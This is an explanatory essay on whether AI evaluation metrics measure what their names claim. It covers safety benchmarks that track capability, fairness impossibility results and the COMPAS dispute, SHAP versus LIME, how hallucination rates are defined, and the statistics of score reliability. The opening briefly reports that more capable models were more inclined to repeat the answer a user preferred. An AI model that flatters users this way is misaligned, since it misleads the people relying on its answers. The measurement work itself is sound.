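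*Safetywashing* found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability. The correlation with the capability score was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For a test of sycophancy it was −0.67, meaning that more capable models were more inclined to repeat the answer a user preferred. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

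The paper's clearest example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common metric called the Brier score, for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the reported confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

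first model: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

second model: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The first model gets a much better score only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with calibration as measured by the Brier score, but 0.20 with calibration as measured by RMS calibration error, which compares confidence directly with the rate of right answers. A catalogue could list both metrics under "calibration", but only RMS calibration error is much use for comparing the calibration of different models.

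The other high correlations are harder to interpret. If more capable models really are more truthful, even a perfect test of truthfulness would correlate with capability, just as accurate measurements of children's feet correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Ren and colleagues allow for this possibility. Their point still holds, because a developer whose truthfulness score rises may have done nothing for truthfulness except build a more capable model.

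Later tests partly support the paper. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on the scoring rule. They studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

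R-Judge's official score also has a more basic flaw. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell some safe cases from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. Their results for seven models seemed to show a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. When they used 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer who checks a new metric against only a few models could therefore find a chance correlation that seems to confirm the metric's label.

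### Unequal preparation

Benchmarks can also disagree because some models were trained for them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe how developers include material relevant to a benchmark's task in a model's training. This distorts comparisons when only some models receive such training, though it isn't cheating, since the models need not have seen the test questions.

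*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks after giving every model the same preparation, which was further training on each benchmark's own practice data before the test. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

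Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training did more than make the models more alike. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra training tended to rank higher on the benchmarks after it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gain in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks from a method that needs no practice data.

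This is mixed evidence for the second premise. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84 after the extra training, so they may have been measuring the same thing all along, with unequal preparation hiding it. But agreement between benchmarks on different subjects rose too. Question-answering benchmarks then agreed with one another at 0.83 and with commonsense benchmarks at 0.81, so sharing a label made hardly any difference to how well benchmarks agreed, as in the table's third pattern.

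The experiment covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and none of the 24 benchmarks tested safety or fairness. It also measured what a model could do after further training, whereas an employer who plans to use a résumé screener as the vendor supplies it needs to know how it performs now, including any effect of the coaching it has already received.

### Separating ability from model size

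Researchers can also try to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Kearns uses a latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology, which treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus error:

score = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) + … + error

The weights show how much a task depends on each ability. If two mathematics tasks have large weights on the same ability and a history task does not, a single model provides both convergent and discriminant evidence.

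Kearns applied this to 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In the ordinary version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to have more of it. Kearns suspected that this "ability" was mostly a stand-in for size, so the thesis proposes a new version in which size affects the abilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this version, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as covering tasks such as counting and simple parsing, the second as reasoning and semantic intuition, and the third as tasks with many steps.

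The dominant factor seems to have disappeared mainly because of the S-shaped curve, although Kearns concludes that including model size exposed it as an illusion. A version with the curve but without model size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The three factors in Kearns's new version also still rise with model size. Because all 19 tasks are multiple choice, the method could not have detected a format effect like the one that Desai and colleagues found. Kearns offers a useful way to test labels but hasn't yet shown that these three abilities are real.

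### Prediction without measurement

An employer might argue that if screeners with high "robustness" scores fail less often, it doesn't matter whether the score really measures robustness. Insurers set premiums using facts that predict claims, without needing a theory of what those facts measure.

Kearns also tested how well different methods could predict models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new model's average error was 1.16. A simpler statistical summary, which does not separate ability from measurement error, had an average error of 1.47, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than model size alone, which had an average error of 3.56. So a summary of past scores can be useful for prediction even if nobody is sure what it measures.

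A metric should be shown to predict something, and there is little evidence that safety metrics do. Wang and colleagues compared three agent-safety benchmarks with outside tests. After they controlled for general knowledge, the largest correlation was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a test of whether models resist being talked into answering forbidden questions. That is encouraging, but the estimate comes from 19 models and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also score compliance with harmful requests, and neither measures harm to anyone outside a test.

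A prediction can also fail when conditions change, and knowing what a metric measures helps an evaluator see when that will happen. Suppose BBQ-accuracy predicts which of today's screeners treat applicants fairly, because screeners that reason poorly make careless mistakes about everyone, but more often about applicants with unfamiliar names. Once all screeners reason well, the remaining unfairness will have other causes, and the metric will stop predicting it. An employer who thought the metric measured bias would have no reason to expect this.

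Fairness raises a further problem, because the employer has to decide what a fairness metric should predict. Discrimination complaints are one candidate, but rejected applicants rarely know how the screener treated anyone else, so an unfair screener may attract few complaints. Lawsuits depend on the law and on who can afford a lawyer. The employer could check whether similar shares of male and female applicants were hired, but that is close to the impact ratio, the metric in question. Each of these outcomes measures fairness imperfectly, and to choose between them the employer would have to decide what fairness is and which outcome best measures it.

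## Metrics with the same name that give different verdicts

Two metrics with the same name can both measure something real and still lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. This happens with metrics for fairness, for explanations of a model's decisions, and for how often language models get facts wrong. Sometimes one of the metrics has a fixable fault. In other cases both are sound, and evaluators disagree because they want to know different things.

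### Three definitions of fairness

Ana and Ben, the two auditors of the résumé screener, have records on 400 applicants, enough to test three common definitions of fairness.

Selection-rate parity means the system selects the same share of each group, which Ana's impact ratio tests. Predictive parity means the people it selects turn out to be suitable equally often in each group. Equal error rates means the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. For a screener, a false positive is an unqualified applicant who advances, and a false negative is a qualified applicant who doesn't.

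| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 80 | 60 |
| Applicants who advanced | 60 | 45 |
| Qualified applicants who advanced | 48 | 36 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| Share of those advanced who were qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6.4% |

The screener fails selection-rate parity but passes predictive parity. It rejects 40% of both qualified men and qualified women, but it is more likely to accept an unqualified man than an unqualified woman. An auditor who reported only one of the last four rows could truthfully call the screener fair or unfair, depending on the row.

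### Why the definitions conflict

The employer might hope to find a better screener that passes every test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is usually impossible, using an equation that connects four quantities for a single group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who really have the property in question, such as being qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those selected who have the property.
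- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the system fails to select.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the system selects.

In a group of N people, Np have the property, and the system correctly selects Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.8, for instance, it makes one wrong selection for every four correct ones. The number of wrong selections is also N(1 − p) × FPR, so the two expressions must be equal:

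N(1 − p) × FPR = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only thing left on the right-hand side that can differ is the base rate. Unequal base rates then force unequal false positive rates. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2:

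first group: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

second group: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

With 1,000 people in each group, the system wrongly selects 100 of the 500 people without the property in the first group and 40 of the 800 in the second. A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.20, the same as the first group's, by making the system wrongly select more people there. The system would then select 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly in the second group, and its PPV there would fall to 0.5. A selected person would have an 80% chance of having the property in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

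The same arithmetic explains Ana's finding. The selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so when PPV and FNR are the same for both sexes, selection rates are proportional to base rates. Among the applicants, 40% of the men and 30% of the women were qualified, so the impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. With this pool of applicants, the employer cannot raise the ratio to 1 without giving up either predictive parity or the equal false negative rates that satisfied Ben.

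Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, is that about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 70% should turn out to have the property being predicted, and likewise for other scores. The second is that people who have the property should receive the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who lack the property should also receive the same average score in both groups.

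A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a system can meet them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but those scores are useless for telling people apart. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black people as low risk about half as often as white people.

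Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the instrument satisfied predictive parity. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that it was calibrated.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for all of these statistical claims. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity when the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or above. Its error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs, including the cut-off of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

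In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The factor p/(1 − p) is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if PPV and the false negative rate had been identical for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance ProPublica found while keeping the predictive parity it cited in its defence.

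The unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considers a policy in which defendants rated high risk receive a longer penalty than others. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months and the rates are 0.20 and 0.05, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in the second.

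The mathematics cannot determine whether that is worse than a rating that means different things for different groups. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Better evidence might settle part of the dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and the error rates both sides cite are also wrong. If the true rates of reoffending were equal, the theorems would not rule out an instrument that was fair by all of these definitions.

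### Three replies to the impossibility results

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can meet all their conditions even approximately only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. How much this matters depends on how large the differences are. The screener's false positive rates differ by less than four percentage points, which many employers might accept. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the difference is 15 points.

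Better prediction narrows that difference. If PPV rises to 0.98 and the false negative rate falls to 0.02, the false positive rates become 0.02 and 0.005. The difference is then only 1.5 percentage points, but one rate is still four times the other because the ratio depends only on the base rates. An auditor who subtracts the rates will therefore see a large improvement where one who divides them sees none.

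Another reply is that the context usually shows which definition to use. Chouldechova considers selection-rate parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for selecting equal proportions of each group. The choice also depends on what a rating leads to. The US federal courts use one risk instrument to decide who should receive help in avoiding further offences. A false positive then gives someone unnecessary help, and a false negative may be worse because it leaves someone without the help they need.

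Context narrows the choice of metric, but people in the same context can still have good reason to prefer different ones, as in the COMPAS dispute. A defendant who would not reoffend may care most about the false positive rate, while a judge may want "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant.

The most useful response may be to change the decision instead of the metric. If a high-risk rating adds 2 months to a penalty instead of 12, the average difference falls from 1.8 months to 0.3, although the instrument is no more accurate. An employer could recruit more qualified women, which would bring the base rates closer together and raise the impact ratio without losing predictive parity. An auditor can recommend such changes but usually can't make them, and still has to decide which metrics to report afterwards.

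### Two explanations of the same decision

SHAP and LIME, the explanation methods that Kaye and Dixon found in official guidance, can conflict in a similar way. Each assigns every input feature a number for its contribution to a single decision by a model.

LIME makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

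SHAP uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Programs usually estimate this average. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline.

Suppose a screener gives 60 points to anyone with a degree or a professional licence, with nothing extra for having both, and 20 points for five years' experience. An applicant with all three scores 80. SHAP starts from a baseline, here an applicant with none of them, and averages what each qualification adds over every order in which the three can be added. The degree adds 60 points in the half of the orders where it comes before the licence and nothing in the other half, so its average contribution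 is 30. The licence also gets 30, and experience gets 20.

Suppose an analyst sets LIME to give almost all the weight to copies that differ from the applicant in a single feature. Removing only the degree or only the licence doesn't change the score, because the applicant still has the other. Removing the experience lowers the score by 20 points. LIME's coefficients are therefore about 0 for both the degree and the licence, and about 20 for experience. This makes experience the only important feature according to LIME, although it is the least important according to SHAP.

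Neither result is wrong. SHAP's numbers divide the credit for the 80 points, while LIME's show what would happen if the applicant lost one qualification. LIME's result also depends on how the analyst weights the eight combinations of the three features. With equal weights, its coefficients become 30, 30 and 20, the same as SHAP's. Two analysts using different weights could each report "the LIME explanation" of this decision and rank the features in opposite orders.

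### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how common such conflicts were. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

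Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six metrics of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the features to have the same rank, the same direction or both. The last two compare how the explanations order a set of features the user chooses.

The researchers then compared six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets, including COMPAS. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes had a negative rank correlation. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, so fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same position in both explanations.

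The results for images were more mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of an image. Two other methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher than the stricter metrics on the COMPAS data, but it overstates how much the methods agree there. The data have only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and two random choices would average about 0.71.

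Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68% of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often disagreement occurs.

How participants chose between explanations is more worrying. According to the paper, in 86% of responses people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement. When KernelSHAP was one of two conflicting options, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. If everyone chose KernelSHAP, explanations would converge without anyone having shown that it was better.

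These results reflect practice in 2022 and involve classifiers much simpler than the language models of 2026. A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often.

If the employer replaces the either-or rule with 30 points for a degree and 30 for a licence, SHAP and LIME agree at any setting. However, an applicant with a degree and experience but no licence now scores 50 instead of 80. The explanations agree because the employer has changed the hiring rule, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer either explanation of the old rule.

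Researchers have also tested explanations on models whose workings they know, although Krishna and colleagues point out that such knowledge is rarely available in practice. These tests can reveal when a method credits a feature the model ignores. They cannot show whether SHAP or LIME is better in the example, where the whole scoring rule is known and both explanations are accurate.

### What counts as a hallucination rate

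The rate of factual errors depends on what the evaluator divides the errors by, even though factual errors seem easier to measure because an evaluator can check each answer. Suppose two language models get the same 1,000 questions and may decline to answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong | 60 | 100 |
| Declined | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 6% | 10% |
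| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 60% | 20% |

Model A is better on the first two error rates and three times worse on the last. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the last one under the name "hallucination rate". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it for the company's benchmark of difficult factual questions:

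hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The company also reports accuracy, the percentage of all questions that a model gets right, and a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 in early December 2026, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 57% (12 / 21).

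Meta's low-cost Muse Ember looks much better on that metric. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives it a hallucination rate of 17.4% and says it rarely hallucinates. But its accuracy was only 21.1%, so it gave wrong answers to 17.4% of the remaining 78.9%, or about 14% of all questions. That is slightly more wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.2 gave, even though Muse Ember's hallucination rate was less than a third as high.

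Other leading models also have high rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. This does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were false.

Model A is the better choice for anyone whose questions resemble the ones in the table, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The hallucination rate is useful for judging how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer. A historian who asks only about obscure events might do better with Model B, which is more likely to respond "I don't know."

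Even for that purpose the comparison is imperfect, because each model's rate is calculated on a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate covers the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, and Muse Ember's covers 79%, presumably including many easier ones. Artificial Analysis could remove this difference by comparing two models only on the questions that neither answered correctly.

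Choosing between some models involves a real trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate for Google's model, so it answered about 5% of all questions incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 21 more questions per hundred correctly, but also about seven more incorrectly. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer checking citations and a student preparing for a quiz could reasonably choose different models on the same evidence.

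The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, a model that declined every question would score 0. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this a rare problem, since every model had attempted at least 42% of the questions. Muse Ember, tested a year later on the revised benchmark, attempted only 36%.

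Evaluators make a similar choice when they combine scores. The version of the overall Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Model A scores 90 on accuracy and 40 on non-hallucination, while Model B scores 50 and 80. When accuracy counts double, as in the index, Model A wins 73 to 60. With equal weights they tie at 65, and when non-hallucination counts double, Model B wins 70 to 57.

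Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted another rule in November for its separate Decision Index. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, and the model's confidence determines where in each half the score falls. A hesitant wrong answer therefore scores higher than a confident wrong one, whereas both count the same in the net score.

These differences easily disappear in news coverage. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the "least likely to hallucinate" without giving a denominator. Artificial Analysis had ranked it second, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 4%.

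### Which disagreements study can remove

Careful study can remove some of these conflicts. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier work on fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest things such as jobs, articles or products. Researchers have used more than 30 of these metrics, often without analysing their limitations.

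Rampisela and colleagues found that some of the metrics produce no score at all in certain cases, because the formula divides by zero. The impact ratio has the same problem if a screener advances nobody. Other metrics have a stated range that no data can reach. Suppose 0 officially means perfectly fair and 1 means completely unfair, but the lowest and highest possible scores are really 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 looks middling, yet it is two-thirds of the way to the worst possible result:

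(0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.67

Some metrics stay close to 0 no matter how unfair the system is, so almost any system looks fair. Others are redundant because they lead to much the same conclusions as an existing metric.

Rampisela and colleagues corrected several of the formulas so that they no longer crash, rescaled them so that 0 and 1 are the fairest and least fair results possible, and published the code. The argument for studying metrics side by side works well here. If two auditors disagreed because one used a faulty formula, both can use the corrected one without changing their minds about what fairness is. The feature agreement metric could benefit from the same rescaling, since its lowest possible score on the COMPAS data is 0.6. Artificial Analysis made a similar repair when it revised ambiguous and erroneous questions for the new version of its benchmark.

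One finding is that metrics of fairness between groups cannot stand in for metrics of fairness between individuals. Suppose a job site gives men and women an average of five suitable suggestions each. If half the people in each group receive ten and the other half receive none, the groups fare equally well but individuals fare very differently. Correcting the formulas would not make the two metrics give the same result, because they measure different kinds of inequality, and an evaluator could reasonably want to know about either.

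Two evaluators can tell which kind of disagreement they have by asking whether it would remain with complete data, correct formulas and published settings. A dispute between analysts who used LIME with different settings may end once they compare those settings. Ana and Ben already have the same records and have made no errors, so more data on the same applicants would not resolve their disagreement. They have to decide whether the employer should be held responsible for the gap in selection rates or only for how the screener treats qualified applicants.

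Studying the metrics is still useful in such cases because it shows people what they would give up with each choice. Before the impossibility results, someone could demand both predictive parity and equal error rates from COMPAS and blame Northpointe for not delivering both. Afterwards, anyone who wanted equal error rates had to accept that a high-risk rating would mean a different likelihood of reoffending for different groups, or propose that courts use the rating differently.

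The second premise fails for labels as broad as "fairness", "explainability" or "hallucination", because sound metrics with the same label measure different things. It can hold for narrower labels. A catalogue could list "share of qualified applicants rejected, by group" separately from "share of all applicants selected, by group", and give the denominator of every error rate. Evaluators could then compare metrics that are meant to measure the same thing, and an employer would see that choosing between the two entries is a decision about hiring.

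## Whether a result can be repeated by the same evaluator and by others

Narrower labels would let evaluators compare metrics of the same thing. That comparison is useful only if the argument's third premise holds, which is that results are stable enough to show which method is better. Suppose Ana writes 200 pairs of résumés, with one clearly stronger in each pair, and the employer's screener picks the stronger one in 140 pairs, or 70%. Her result is repeatable if she runs the test again with the same set-up and gets about 70%. It is reproducible if Ben runs the test with his own software and wording of the instructions and also gets about 70%.

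A result that one evaluator can repeat may not be reproducible by others. For example, if Ana's software cuts off long answers and counts them as wrong, it will do so on every run. Her results will be consistent, but they will differ from Ben's if his software doesn't cut off long answers.

### Why a score changes

| What changes | Example | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Ana writes another 200 pairs of the same kind | Use more items |
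| Trials | The screener gets the same pair twice and answers differently | Run each item several times |
| Prompt | Ben words the instructions differently | Try several wordings |
| Settings | Ben allows longer answers, or a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random | Repeat the test at other settings |
| Provider | Two companies host the same model, one of them in a compressed version | Repeat the test with another host |
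| Judge | A different language model scores the answers | Use several judges and check them against people |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, trials and prompt wordings as samples from a larger pool. An evaluator can reduce the error they introduce by averaging over more of them within one test design. The temperature, the model and the scoring method are fixed choices. A thousand more answers at one temperature don't show what would happen at another, so the evaluator has to run the test under other designs, or at least report how much the result depends on the choice.

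Someone also has to decide which wordings count as the same prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. If Ben's instructions tell the screener to favour long experience and Ana's don't, Ben and Ana are running different tests, and averaging their results would not give a better estimate of what either test measures.

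### The error in a score of 70%

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of items to another. If Ana's 200 pairs are a random sample of all the similar pairs she could have written, it is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.032

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Ana should report 70%, give or take 6.4 points. A rival screener that scored 74% might be no better. She would need four times as many pairs to halve the error.

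Writing good pairs takes work, so Ana might prefer to run the same 200 several times. Suppose the screener always chooses correctly in 100 of the pairs, always chooses wrongly in 20, and is right half the time in the other 80. Its average is still 70%. The 0.21 in the formula (0.7 × 0.3) then splits into 0.11 for differences between pairs and 0.10 for the screener's inconsistency on the same pair. More trials shrink only the second part:

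standard error = √((0.11 + 0.10 ÷ trials per pair) ÷ 200)

If Ana only wants to know how the screener does on these 200 pairs, she can leave out the 0.11, because she isn't drawing conclusions about other pairs.

| Trials per pair | Standard error for these 200 pairs | Standard error for all similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

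With enough trials, Ana can learn exactly how the screener does on her pairs, but her estimate for pairs she didn't write will still be uncertain by 2.3 points.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The last two columns of that table correspond to a distinction in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

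The employer cares about future applicants and so needs generalized accuracy. But even generalized accuracy applies only to applicants who resemble the ones in Ana's pairs. If she wrote résumés for office jobs and the employer is hiring welders, the standard error does not account for the error this mismatch causes.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that other fields use widely and AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. If p is the probability of a right answer, then:

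log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher. The technique treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, so it estimates generalized accuracy.

The NIST team tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its accuracy estimates were close to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

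The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, how hard a question was for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers assigned. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers' labels may be wrong.

The technique also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task than to the logic task, where repeating the same questions would be relatively more useful.

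### Agreement between judges

Many automated evaluations use a language model as the grader, as NAAIMES notes in its guide, and this adds another source of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined scores from repeated calls to judge models. Stable differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variation in scores, and the other 44.7% was noise from a judge scoring the same question again.

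The first figure is a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Averaging five scores would cut the noise to a fifth and raise the coefficient from 0.55 to 0.86:

0.553 ÷ (0.553 + 0.447 ÷ 5) = 0.86

That makes the judge's verdict repeatable, but a different judge might reach a different one. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts, and only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. Another third came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the rest came from models disagreeing about particular texts. Scoring consistently higher doesn't change which text comes first, but it changes which texts pass a fixed threshold.

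Evaluators often check a judge by counting how often it agrees with a person. Suppose a judge and a person grade the same 100 answers, each passes 90, and their grades match on 90.

| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 |

Agreement of 90% sounds good, but the judge missed half of the ten answers that the human failed. Two graders who each passed 90 answers at random would agree on 82 of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders improved on chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

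kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. An evaluator who reports only "90% agreement" hides that difference.

### How noise can make one property look like two

Noise also affects the evidence on whether metrics measure what they are named for. Two fairness metrics may have a low correlation because they measure different things, or only because one or both are unreliable.

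Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that a reliability coefficient is the square of the correlation between observed scores and the scores that would remain without error. Each metric therefore weakens a correlation by the square root of its reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7:

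0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58

With these reliabilities, two metrics would show a correlation of only 0.65 even if they measured exactly the same property. The observed 0.58 is close to that limit, so without noise the metrics would rank models almost identically. An evaluator who saw only the 0.58 might conclude that they measure two separate but related properties.

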